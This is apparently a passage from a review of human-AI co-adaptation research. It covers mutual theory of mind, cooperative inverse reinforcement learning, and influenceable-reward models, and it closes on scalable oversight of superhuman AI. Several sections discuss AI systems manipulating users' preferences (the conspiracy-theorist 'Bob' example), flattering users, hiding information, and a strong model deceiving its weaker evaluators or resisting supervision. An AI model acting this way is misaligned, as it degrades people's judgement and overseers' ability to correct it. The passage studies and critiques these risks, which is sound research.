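| Accuracy of the team | 100% | 94% |

She still reads the handwritten letters and trusts the typed ones, so 12 errors get through. A spot check of a dozen random typed letters may not help, because there is a 38% chance that the assistant is right about all of them.

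Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem as one of backward compatibility, a term from software engineering. An update is compatible with a person's experience if the new version is still right where the old one was right. They measure this as the share of the old version's correct answers that stay correct, which here is 148 out of 160, or 92.5%. On data from three high-stakes domains, they found that ordinary training methods don't produce compatible updates. In their experiments, an incompatible update could hurt the team's performance even if it was more accurate.

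Their remedy is to change what the training penalises:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it penalises new errors more heavily than old ones. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each new error adds a further λ, the new version, with 20 errors, 12 of them new, has a total loss of 20 + 12λ. Suppose the supplier could instead offer a version with 30 errors, all on handwritten letters. None of these errors are new, so its total is 30 whatever λ is, and training favours it once λ exceeds about 0.83. This version is only 85% accurate, but the team gets every letter right because the administrator checks the handwritten ones.

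The best update for her may not be the best for her colleagues. A colleague who covers her holiday, knows nothing about handwriting and accepts all the assistant's decisions would get 90% right with the incompatible version and 85% with the compatible one. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fits the extra penalty to each user. Picking the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the spread was 17 points, so some users gained a lot and others almost nothing.

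Compatibility also has a drawback, because the administrator would have to read all the handwritten letters for as long as the supplier preserved the old fault. If she instead learned where the new version fails, the team could have the better AI and still catch its errors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an AI on subgroups of cases and tell its users how it performs on each. With the update, the supplier might tell her that the assistant now reads handwriting well but often misjudges typed emails with an older message pasted underneath. This works only if the errors have a pattern, because otherwise she would have to read all 160 typed letters.

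The hospital could also find the changes itself by running last month's letters through both versions and listing the ones where the decisions differ. In this example there are 44, of which the update fixed 32 and broke 12. Reading them would take her a morning and show her the new fault before it harmed any patient.

There is still little evidence on which kinds of AI error people can learn to handle. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published seven years after the experiments with Marvin, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

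### Mutual theory of mind

In all these experiments, only the person forms a picture of the other side. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others know, want and feel "theory of mind". In mutual theory of mind, a person and an AI each form such a picture of the other and update it as they interact.

Wang and Goel (2022), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, describe the process in three stages, which might go like this at the hospital:

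1. **The AI builds a picture of the user.** The assistant notices that the administrator has opened the letters about legal deadlines first all week. It infers that deadlines matter most to her and moves those letters to the top.
2. **The user recognises the picture.** She sees the new order and works out what the assistant thinks she wants. She also learns that it keeps track of what she opens.
3. **The AI revises its picture.** She tells it that she only did this because of an audit. It drops the inference and tells her so.

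Without the reply in the third stage, she wouldn't know whether the assistant had understood her. Wang and Goel name three elements that operate throughout: interpretation (each side's picture of the other), feedback (what each side does or says because of that picture) and mutuality (how each side's feedback shapes the other's picture).

Mistakes can pass back and forth in such a loop. Wang and Goel note that people use simpler commands when they believe a chatbot can't understand complicated ones, and that a chatbot gives simpler answers when it infers that the user's needs are simple. The administrator might start with three-word requests because she expects little. The assistant answers in one line, which reinforces her low expectations, and she never finds out that it could have compared this month's complaints with last year's.

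A person and an AI can each have a model of the other without the process being mutual. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024), which explores mutual theory of mind through design fictions (invented stories about future products), also requires that the person understand what the AI knows about her, that the AI represent what she thinks about it, and that both be able to update. A shopping site that profiles its customers doesn't meet this standard, because most customers have little idea what it has inferred about them.

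### What students thought of Jill Watson

*Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Saha and colleagues, 2021) examines whether an AI can tell what its users think of it. For ten weeks, a virtual teaching assistant called Jill Watson answered questions about how the class was run on the discussion forum of an online Georgia Tech course with 376 students. Every two weeks, students could fill in a survey on how human, intelligent and likeable they found Jill Watson.

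The class's views of how human and how intelligent Jill Watson was changed significantly over the term, and these views correlated with how students worded their questions to it. Wordier questions were associated with a lower opinion of Jill Watson, while questions that were easier to read, more positive, more varied and better adapted to its answers were associated with a higher one.

This is encouraging for the first stage of the framework, since an AI could estimate its users' opinions without interrupting them with a survey. But the estimates describe the class as a whole, so they are less useful for an assistant that has to adapt to one person. The study also tested only whether such estimates were feasible, not whether students would have understood Jill Watson better or got more help from it if it had acted on them.

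### Making burgers with an AI

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether an AI that models its partner makes a better teammate. They built a virtual kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where a person and an AI agent each control a chef and prepare burgers against the clock. The kitchen is a narrow ring-shaped room, so the two can easily get in each other's way. The agent combined GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with hand-written rules for quick reactions.

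The team could switch on a theory of mind module. Every 75 steps of a 500-step game, the module read the game's history and wrote a short note about the human player. In one note, it inferred that the player went for orders about to expire, liked to prepare bread first and might not follow the agent's suggestions. The agent then used the note to plan its own work.

Eighty people took part, and the researchers kept the data from 68. Each participant played three games with each version of the agent, knowing only that there were two versions. The researchers also divided participants into four groups by who could send messages. The table gives the average of the participants' best scores.

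| Who could send messages | People | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The module made no significant difference to the score. Averaged over all 68 people, the best score was about 171 with either agent. The agent with the module did about 2 percentage points more of the work, and Zhang and colleagues write that it reduced failures of cooperation.

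The module didn't improve performance, but it changed people's impressions. They agreed more strongly that the agent with the module understood them (d = 0.336), a modest but clear effect. They also agreed more that they understood the agent, though that effect was very small (d = 0.177). In the two groups that could send messages, people found the game easier with the module.

The module may have brought no gain because it was not very good. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested both agents with a rule-based partner and reported that the module significantly improved the score, from 115.5 to 136. But each agent played only ten games, and the scores varied a lot. A standard t-test on the published figures gives p ≈ 0.12, so chance could easily explain the gap. People may also have adapted to whichever agent they got, which would leave less for the module to add. Stronger models exist now,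 and the result may not hold for them.

Surprisingly, teams did best when nobody could send messages and worst when both sides could, though the gap was only about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger. Most participants who could send messages sent less than one per game. They had to take a hand off the game to click one of 11 prepared messages with the mouse, and many found it hard to read the agent's messages while cooking. Instead, they watched what the agent did. This is a good reason to avoid chat in a fast game, but not in slower work, where an administrator may have all morning to tell her assistant about an audit.

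Later work has mostly developed the argument without settling this question. Chen and colleagues report that researchers at a 2025 workshop most often named a lack of theory about human-AI interaction as the barrier to progress. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) studies mutual theory of mind in simulated conversations between users and assistants. Simulations are easy to run and can cover many kinds of user, but we can't learn from them whether real users would have caught more errors.

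### Does the AI need a theory of mind?

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a false-belief story. In a version set at the hospital, the administrator puts a letter about chest pain in today's folder and goes to lunch. While she is away, a colleague moves it to the folder for closed cases. Someone with a theory of mind would say that she will look in today's folder when she comes back, because she doesn't know her colleague moved the letter.

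Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in 2023 that recent language models could solve most stories of this kind, and suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied that small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, could make a model fail, though they would not confuse a child who understood the story. In Ullman's view, the model might be matching a familiar kind of story without tracking what the character knows.

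Part of this dispute is about what it means to have a theory of mind. More varied tests can settle whether models reliably predict people's beliefs in unfamiliar situations, and newer models may well pass them. Test scores won't persuade sceptics who think a theory of mind requires an inner grasp of what a belief is.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that good collaboration doesn't depend on whether an AI genuinely understands minds. An AI can predict human behaviour statistically without such understanding, and people need a system that supports mutual adaptation. The paper therefore proposes replacing isolated tests with studies of how people and AI work together over a whole project. It also warns that pretending an AI has theory of mind might make collaboration worse.

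This seems right about the inner grasp, since the administrator needs her letter found, whatever goes on inside the assistant. But the tests are still useful because they also probe reliability. Suppose the hospital's software emails her whenever somebody moves a letter. She will then know about the move, and an assistant that has only learned the familiar story will waste her time with a warning. If the email fails to arrive, the assistant may wrongly assume that she knows, and a patient with chest pain will wait while the letter sits in the wrong folder. To get both cases right, an assistant needs to keep track of what she has seen, which doesn't require a mind.

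The burger experiment supports the warning about pretending. People felt better understood by the agent with the module, yet they scored no better with it. Zhang and colleagues also found that people couldn't reliably tell which agent understood them better, so feeling understood is weak evidence that the agent understands. People readily apply social rules to computers, often without thinking, so a fluent assistant that remembers their names will seem more understanding whether or not it has understood their work.

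### What a close model of the user can cost

An AI that models its user can use the model to correct her or to please her, and these aims can conflict. Wang and Goel hope that an agent that can infer what people think of it will adapt to their needs, or even nudge them towards a better mental model. If the assistant infers that the administrator thinks it reads handwriting perfectly, it could warn her about the scans, which would lower her opinion of it, or it could write in a way that keeps her opinion high. Wang and colleagues describe a higher rating for intelligence as a desirable perception, but a rating can be too high. A company that trains its assistant to raise such ratings would then be training it to give people a worse mental model.

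*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that an AI build a model of the user to help her build an accurate model of the AI. For instance, an assistant could show her an example of a scanning error if it knew she was unfamiliar with them, and skip the example for an expert. But the same knowledge would also help the assistant persuade her of something false, and she would have difficulty telling whether she was being informed or misled, just as the users of biased writing assistants mostly didn't notice that their opinions had shifted.

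An AI's picture of its user can also be wrong. Wang and Goel point out that people sometimes credit AI systems with a superhuman ability to read emotions and personalities. People who believe this may accept a false description of themselves, or at least not dispute it. The invented stories in *Expedient Assistance* include cases where the person's picture of the AI and the AI's picture of the person don't match, with material consequences for the person. If the assistant decided after one bad week that the administrator was careless, it might start hiding difficult letters from her, and she could hardly correct a judgement she didn't know about.

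A record that shows which letters she opens first also shows how fast she works and when she gets tired, which raises a privacy concern because her employer might like to see it. The students in the Jill Watson study gave their consent, the researchers anonymised their data, and the instructor didn't see their survey answers. A hospital that buys an assistant would have to insist on similar terms in the contract.

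Many of the benefits don't require a detailed profile. To work well with the administrator, the assistant mostly needs to know what she has already read, what she is trying to finish today and which of its faults she knows about. It doesn't need to know whether she is an anxious person. It could keep what it needs in a short file that she can read, edit and delete.

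## Formal models in which human and AI adapt to each other

Wang and Goel describe in words how a person and an AI revise their understanding of each other. A mathematical model must define more precisely what each side can do, what each side knows and how the result is scored, so its definitions show which parts of the human are fixed and which can change. Four models published between 2016 and 2026 differ a great deal in which parts can change.

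### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what she does, assuming she acts as well as she can. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method for alignment. First, a robot that adopted the human's wants as its own would watch her reach for coffee every morning and learn to want coffee. Designers can fix this by giving the robot a permanent aim of getting her what she wants. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. She doesn't show where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would stop to explain these things, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, but the method doesn't allow for either.

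Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), treats alignment as a game between a human and a robot. The game has six elements:

- the possible states of the world;
- the actions open to the human and those open to the robot;
- a rule for how the world changes after they act;
- a reward function with a parameter θ, which stands for what the human cares about;
- the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
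- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and receive the same reward, R. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The shared reward links the two directions of alignment because both the human and the robot benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, although the rules of the game don't require either.

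### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game that Stuart Russell, a co-author, also uses in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

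If she were alone, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. One of each is worth 1 to her, while two paperclips are worth 2θ, which is more when θ is above 0.5, and two staples are worth more when it is below.

Suppose the robot expects her to act as if she were alone. It estimates θ from her choice, then picks whatever is best for m, the average of the values that remain possible. Since 90 paperclips are worth 90m and 50 of each are worth 50, the robot makes only paperclips when m is above 5/9, or about 0.556. Similarly, it makes only staples when m is below 4/9.

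| She makes | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | θ is above 0.5, on average 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 2θ + 90θ = 92θ |
| 1 of each | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 staples | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

She can work all this out too. Making one of each is now her best choice if 51 is more than both of the other totals:

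51 > 92θ, so θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554

51 > 92(1 − θ), so θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446

The human should make one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554, because she anticipates how the robot will interpret her choice. The robot's best response stays the same when it takes this into account. Its average estimate of θ is still 0.5 after one of each, and rises to about 0.78 after two paperclips.

Slides by Russell that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published work through the case of θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth $1.02 to the human and one of each item is worth $1.00, so she gives up two cents by making one of each. But she ends the game with $51.00 instead of $46.92, because the robot doesn't respond by making only staples.

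Most of the benefit in this game comes from letting the robot see her choice. A robot that ignored her would always make 50 of each, and they would average 51.5 over all values of θ. If she acts as though alone and the robot learns from it, the average is 69. Her deliberate teaching raises it only to about 69.3, because it changes the result for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, where it adds 2.5 on average. The game shows that a good teacher should sometimes depart from what she would do alone, but the size of the gain depends on the numbers chosen for the game.

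It also depends on both players knowing the code. In the same game, two staples could mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips could mean "make staples". This reversed code would also be stable, because neither player would gain by abandoning it alone. If θ is 0.9 and the robot follows the reversed code, the human gets 81.2 by making two staples and only 10.8 by making two paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve for the best pair of strategies by assuming that the players agree on them beforehand, though they accept that nobody can program a person in this way. They leave the problem of how two independent players arrive at a common code for later work.

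### Teaching a robot that expects an expert

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated grid where some areas were more rewarding than others. A program playing the human steered the robot for the first half of the game, then the robot continued alone from a random position. An "expert" program went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. In the paper's example, an "instructive" program visited both good areas. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations.

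An administrator who trains her assistant by sorting only the ten most urgent letters is behaving like the expert. The assistant sees what belongs at the top, but not how she would rank an angry letter about parking. Including that letter at the bottom of her examples would teach the assistant more than adding an eleventh urgent one.

How much the robot learns also depends on how well it expects the human to behave. In another test, the researchers varied this expectation from random to perfect behaviour. The robot learned nothing from her when it expected random behaviour. When it expected perfection, it learned less than it could have, because many different preferences would lead a perfect player to take the same route. It did best when it expected her to be good but fallible.

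Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games, which also works without assuming that the human is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human still taught the robot, and the robot served her better when it treated her actions as teaching. These results are solutions to a game, so they show which strategies would work well in it, not how people behave.

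In CIRL, the human can change her behaviour but not her preferences, because θ, which represents them, is fixed from the start. She can learn how the robot interprets her and choose her actions accordingly, which is a mathematical version of having a good mental model. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, mentions later versions, now called assistance games, in which people are imperfectly rational or don't know their own preferences. The latter would suit an administrator who hasn't decided where legal deadlines belong. But discovering a preference is different from acquiring a new one, and Russell lists changeable preferences as an open problem. One worry is that an AI would have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

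### When the AI can change what the person wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, presents a model built for this problem. It begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. It can't satisfy both requests. In a worse version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

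The standard model of an AI's decisions, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how states change and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each possible value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's action can affect the next θ as well as the next state. The same event can then receive different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

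Their simplest example is Bob, who is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy material, which puts him in the second state, or do nothing, which returns him to the first. Natural Bob scores being shown the material at −100, and conspiracy-theorist Bob scores it at 100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores that Bob gives at the time, and doing nothing scores zero. Over H steps of constant influence, the total is

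−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This is positive when there are more than two steps, so the AI's best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The calculation adds Bob's scores from before the change to his scores from after it, as though they were on the same scale and had equal authority.

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he later comes to like it, while the other Bob wants the AI always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no strategy is best according to every version of the person that could come about. Maximising reward is then an incomplete instruction, because somebody has to choose which version's reward to maximise.

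They compare eight ways to choose.

| Standard | Who judges | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her to develop further |
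| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave her development as it would have been | Often allows the AI to do nothing else but wait |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Weakens the AI and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to make that declaration |
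| ParetoUD | Every version she could become must find the result at least as good as having no AI | May rule out everything but inaction |

Judging by the person's initial wishes can fail, even though it looks safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this wish encourages him until he becomes one. He hates being a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

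Existing training methods roughly resemble some of these standards. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. The preference training of Ouyang and colleagues is similar to final reward, because contractors compare answers after reading them, when a flattering or overconfident answer may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is one way to understand why language models flatter people.

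Making the AI plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. It gives the AI less reason to attempt kinds of influence that take many steps or bring rewards only later. But it also leaves the AI no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets attention today but loses the user's trust next month. An AI that planned further ahead would take that loss into account.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour when preferences change. This conclusion is easier to reach than it seems, because their definition treats a situation as ambiguous unless there is complete agreement about which strategy is best. If a person might come to prefer a different font, and the font affects that choice, the situation is by this definition as ambiguous as Bob's. It may be better to judge how serious a case is by whether any useful help would pass ParetoUD. In the font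 case, the AI could probably do a lot that both versions of the person would welcome, whereas with Bob it can only do nothing.

The harder problem is that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the conspiracy material were replaced with exercise classes that Bob dreads at first and then loves, every number could stay the same, although many people would now want the AI to persist. Carroll and colleagues make the same point. The eight standards differ in whose judgement counts and how far ahead the AI looks, but none depends on whether the AI changed Bob's mind with evidence or with flattery. Somebody could write a standard that does, but would first have to tell the AI which methods of persuasion are acceptable. We therefore still need the rough test for the administrator who began counting closed letters, which is whether she could defend the change if she knew how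 it came about.

This model allows almost anything about the human to change, including her deepest aims, but only the AI takes actions, and the model treats her reactions as part of the environment. In CIRL, the human chooses her own actions, but her aims are fixed. A model in which she could notice the AI's influence and resist it would have to let her both change and act.

### Training both sides at once

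Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, propose a framework called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, or BiCA, in which both sides learn. It has five neural networks:

- the AI's policy, which chooses its movements;
- a human surrogate, which stands in for the person, acts and sends messages;
- a protocol generator, which learns a code for the AI's messages;
- a representation mapper, which translates the surrogate's internal picture of the task into the AI's, so that the researchers can compare them;
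- an instructor, which sends the surrogate occasional guidance.

BiCA rewards success at the task and adds penalties for complicated messages, mismatched internal pictures and frequent instruction. It also gives each side a budget for change. The penalty on the human side is

λ × max(0, D − τ)

where D measures how far the surrogate's behaviour has moved from where it started, τ is the amount of movement allowed, and λ rises while the surrogate is over budget. Li and Song use the Kullback-Leibler divergence for D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

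The main task, MapTalk, takes place on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The surrogate sees the whole map, while the AI sees only the nine squares around it and has to reach a goal within 80 steps. They exchange short messages such as compass directions and numbers. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and they lose 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and a little for each word. In the baseline, only the AI adapts.

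| Measure | BiCA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| Average steps | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Bidirectional alignment score | 68.9% | 56.5% |
| Mutual adaptation rate | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Protocol convergence | 84.3% | 19.5% |

Li and Song acknowledge that no real people took part. The surrogate is a program with some human-like flaws, such as garbling 5% of its message tokens and updating its code only 10% of the time when it has a reason to. Training also directly adjusts the surrogate to do well with this AI, and no developer can adjust an administrator that way. BiCA therefore faces the obstacle that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified in 2016.

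The comparison is weak even as a simulation. The baseline fixes the surrogate's behaviour but also switches off the learned protocol, the mapper and the instructor. Any of these changes could account for the extra 15 points of success, so the result doesn't show that human adaptation caused them. The baseline's poor scores for mutual adaptation and protocol convergence are expected, since it can do little of either.

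The follow-up tests raise a bigger doubt about the 85.5% success rate. Li and Song changed one setting at a time, such as the size of a network or the strictness of the budgets, and the 15 variants they reported reached the goal between 3% and 16% of the time. Either small changes in any direction sharply reduce the success rate, or the two sets of results come from different conditions. Li and Song don't explain the gap. They describe 500 test episodes per variant, but every success rate is a multiple of 1/32, which would fit a test of 32 episodes better. Four of the variants also score exactly 0.500 on both of the paper's alignment measures, which looks more like a default value than a result.

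The abstract claims that learned codes beat handmade ones by 84% and that adaptation on both sides made the system 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions, but no table supports either claim. BiCA is best understood as a testable design rather than as evidence that mutual adaptation works.

One part of that design worth keeping is its attempt to measure alignment between the two sides. Li and Song's alignment score averages how well each side predicts the other, how they respond to small changes in the code, how similar their internal pictures are, how safely they handle unfamiliar maps and how efficiently they work. The last two mostly measure performance, so a team could raise its score by getting better at the task without its members understanding each other any better.

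In BiCA, the human can change her movements, her messages and her internal picture of the task, up to the budget, but not her goal, since reaching the target square always earns 50 points. The budget limits how much she changes, not whether the change is good. Suppose the administrator used to read half of the handwritten letters herself. If she now reads 80%, the divergence from her old habit is

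0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

If she now reads only 20%, it is also 0.19. BiCA would penalise learning about the handwriting fault as much as losing interest in the letters. Li and Song say that setting proper limits on an AI's influence over people requires more than a technical bound, and this example supports that claim.

### Scoring the whole interaction

Chen and colleagues argue that the thing to optimise is a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of situations and actions as a person and an AI work together. Ordinary preference training scores one answer at a time. Their alternative maximises the expected value of a sum over all the steps t of the interaction:

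Σ r*(xₜ, human's actionₜ, AI's actionₜ; everything before t)

The score now depends on what both collaborators do and on their history. Each also has a hidden state, such as goals, beliefs, expertise and mental models, that the other can't observe directly. In the paper's example, a software developer starts by relying on a coding assistant, becomes cautious after some wrong answers, and relies on it more again once it proves dependable. As her reliance changes over time, the same suggestion might help her or mislead her.

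The two objectives can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose the hospital's assistant can send the administrator a clean ranking or one that flags five doubtful scans. She prefers the clean one because checking flags takes ten minutes, so if the supplier trains on her choices between single rankings, the assistant will learn to drop the flags. Suppose also that a clean ranking is worth 10 on the first morning, but she then stops opening scans and each of the next nine mornings is worth 6. A flagged ranking is worth 8 every morning. Over ten mornings the clean rankings total 64 and the flagged ones 80, so an assistant trained on the whole sequence would learn to keep the flags.

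Chen and colleagues also say that a person and an AI complement each other at a given step when their joint reward is higher than either could earn alone, given the same history. The average human-AI combination failed this standard in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. But the standard applies to one step at a time, so a team could meet it every morning while the administrator slowly lost the skill that made her useful.

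The formula is hard to use because r* has to be obtained first. A supplier can ask her which of two rankings she prefers, but she would struggle to compare two versions of the next six months. Her hidden state also includes her goals, so the AI's actions can change them. The formula doesn't settle Carroll and colleagues' question of which version of her should then judge the outcome.

Chen and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that an AI rewarded for good results later on might influence people's beliefs, trust or attention in ways those people never endorsed, for example by withholding information. They see this as a reason to study the problem rather than avoid it. Their position paper, based on a two-day workshop with 70 participants in September 2025, contains no experiment that trains an AI on the new objective.

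Of the four models, this one gives the human the most freedom. She acts, learns, and may come to trust the AI more or want different things. Only the AI's behaviour can be trained, which is more realistic than BiCA's arrangement. However, reinforcement learning needs a great many interactions, and Chen and colleagues note that interactions with real people are expensive to collect. Training with a simulated person is cheaper, but the AI may adapt too closely to that partner, as in self-play.

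## Whether the framework applies to AI that surpasses people

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human knows what she wants and the robot has to find out. When an AI surpasses people, they also lack knowledge that it has, and it can produce answers that nobody around it can judge. The framework's evidence comes mostly from studies of less capable assistants. In 2024, Shen and colleagues added that this might change, but in their 2025 text they still write that current systems "lag behind humans in many tasks".

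That is probably still true of many tasks, but it is a poor default for a framework about the long term. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov in 1997. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The framework does have a category for AI that outperforms its user, the AI tutor, but tutoring is an easy case because the pupil can take an exam to check whether the lessons worked.

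Suppose the hospital's next assistant judges medical risk better than any of its nurses. It ranks a letter about itchy skin and poor appetite third, when a nurse would have ranked it 150th. The nurse can't tell whether the assistant has recognised early liver disease or made a mistake.

### Safeguarding co-adaptation

For such systems, Shen and colleagues mainly propose "safeguarding co-adaptation". They worry that instrumental actions, the steps an AI takes toward its final goal, may harm people even if the goal sounds harmless, so they want people to be able to understand these steps and intervene. The proposal has parts for both the AI and its supervisors, and most of these parts already have names.

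| Proposal | What changes | Existing name |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that people can read, with an override to stop them | The AI | Corrigibility (designing AI that accepts correction) |
| Checking the AI's account of itself against activity inside its neural network | The tools for inspecting it | Interpretability |
| Dashboards, alerts and automatic monitors | The supervisor's tools | Scalable oversight |
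| Practice on simulated scenarios, with feedback | The supervisor | Operator training |

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge themselves. In the 2024 text, Shen and colleagues describe it as reducing the effort of supervision and assisting the supervisors. That description covers the dashboards and monitors, while only the practice scenarios require people to change. In 2025, they almost concede that scalable oversight overlaps with safeguarding co-adaptation. The body of the paper lists safeguarding co-adaptation as the last of three future challenges, but the conclusion lists "scalable oversight" in its place.

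All four parts get harder to use once the AI is better than its supervisor. The nurse can read the step "moved up because of itching and poor appetite" and press the override, but she doesn't know whether she should override it.

Shen and colleagues propose monitors that learn an AI's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. These monitors would miss an error that was there from the start, such as an assistant ranking apologetic patients too low since its first day, and they might flag an unusually good decision.

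Training for supervisors is more promising, but somebody has to know the answers to the exercises. The hospital could use last year's letters, since it now knows which patients turned out to be ill, but it couldn't write an exercise about a kind of illness that only the assistant recognises.

### Supervising something stronger than the supervisor

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main methods of scalable oversight. One breaks a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. Another replaces most human feedback with AI feedback. In debate, AI models argue against each other under rules that people set, and a person decides who won. Related work on weak-to-strong generalisation tests whether a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training an AI that surpasses them.

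Debate would give the nurse a second AI that argues for putting the letter 150th. It might point out that the patient mentions a new washing powder. Proponents hope that she can recognise a good objection even if she would never have thought of it.

There is some evidence for these methods. In one experiment that Zeng and colleagues cite, researchers used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's capability. But the experiment dates from 2023, and a method that worked on GPT-4 may not work on much stronger models. Zeng and colleagues add that a strong model might deceive its weaker evaluators, and that a superintelligence might resist supervision or have no reason to keep learning from its supervisors. The experiment couldn't test for these behaviors because GPT-4 wasn't trying to evade supervision.

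*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, a 2024 position paper, proposes a system in which human experts contribute as little as possible. One model writes questions to expose a second model's weaknesses, and a third criticises the answers so that the second can improve. Limiting the experts' role is sensible if they are scarce and can't judge the answers, but it leaves little room for aligning humans to AI. A bidirectional approach would also include checking whether the experts learn anything from the system, which requires evidence that people can learn from an AI that surpasses them.

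### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for chess ideas that people didn't have. They looked for patterns of activity that accompanied a particular plan, and kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and another program could learn to play better from examples of it. They then made chess puzzles from each pattern they kept.

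Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, solved a set of these puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles and finally solved new puzzles about the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
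| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

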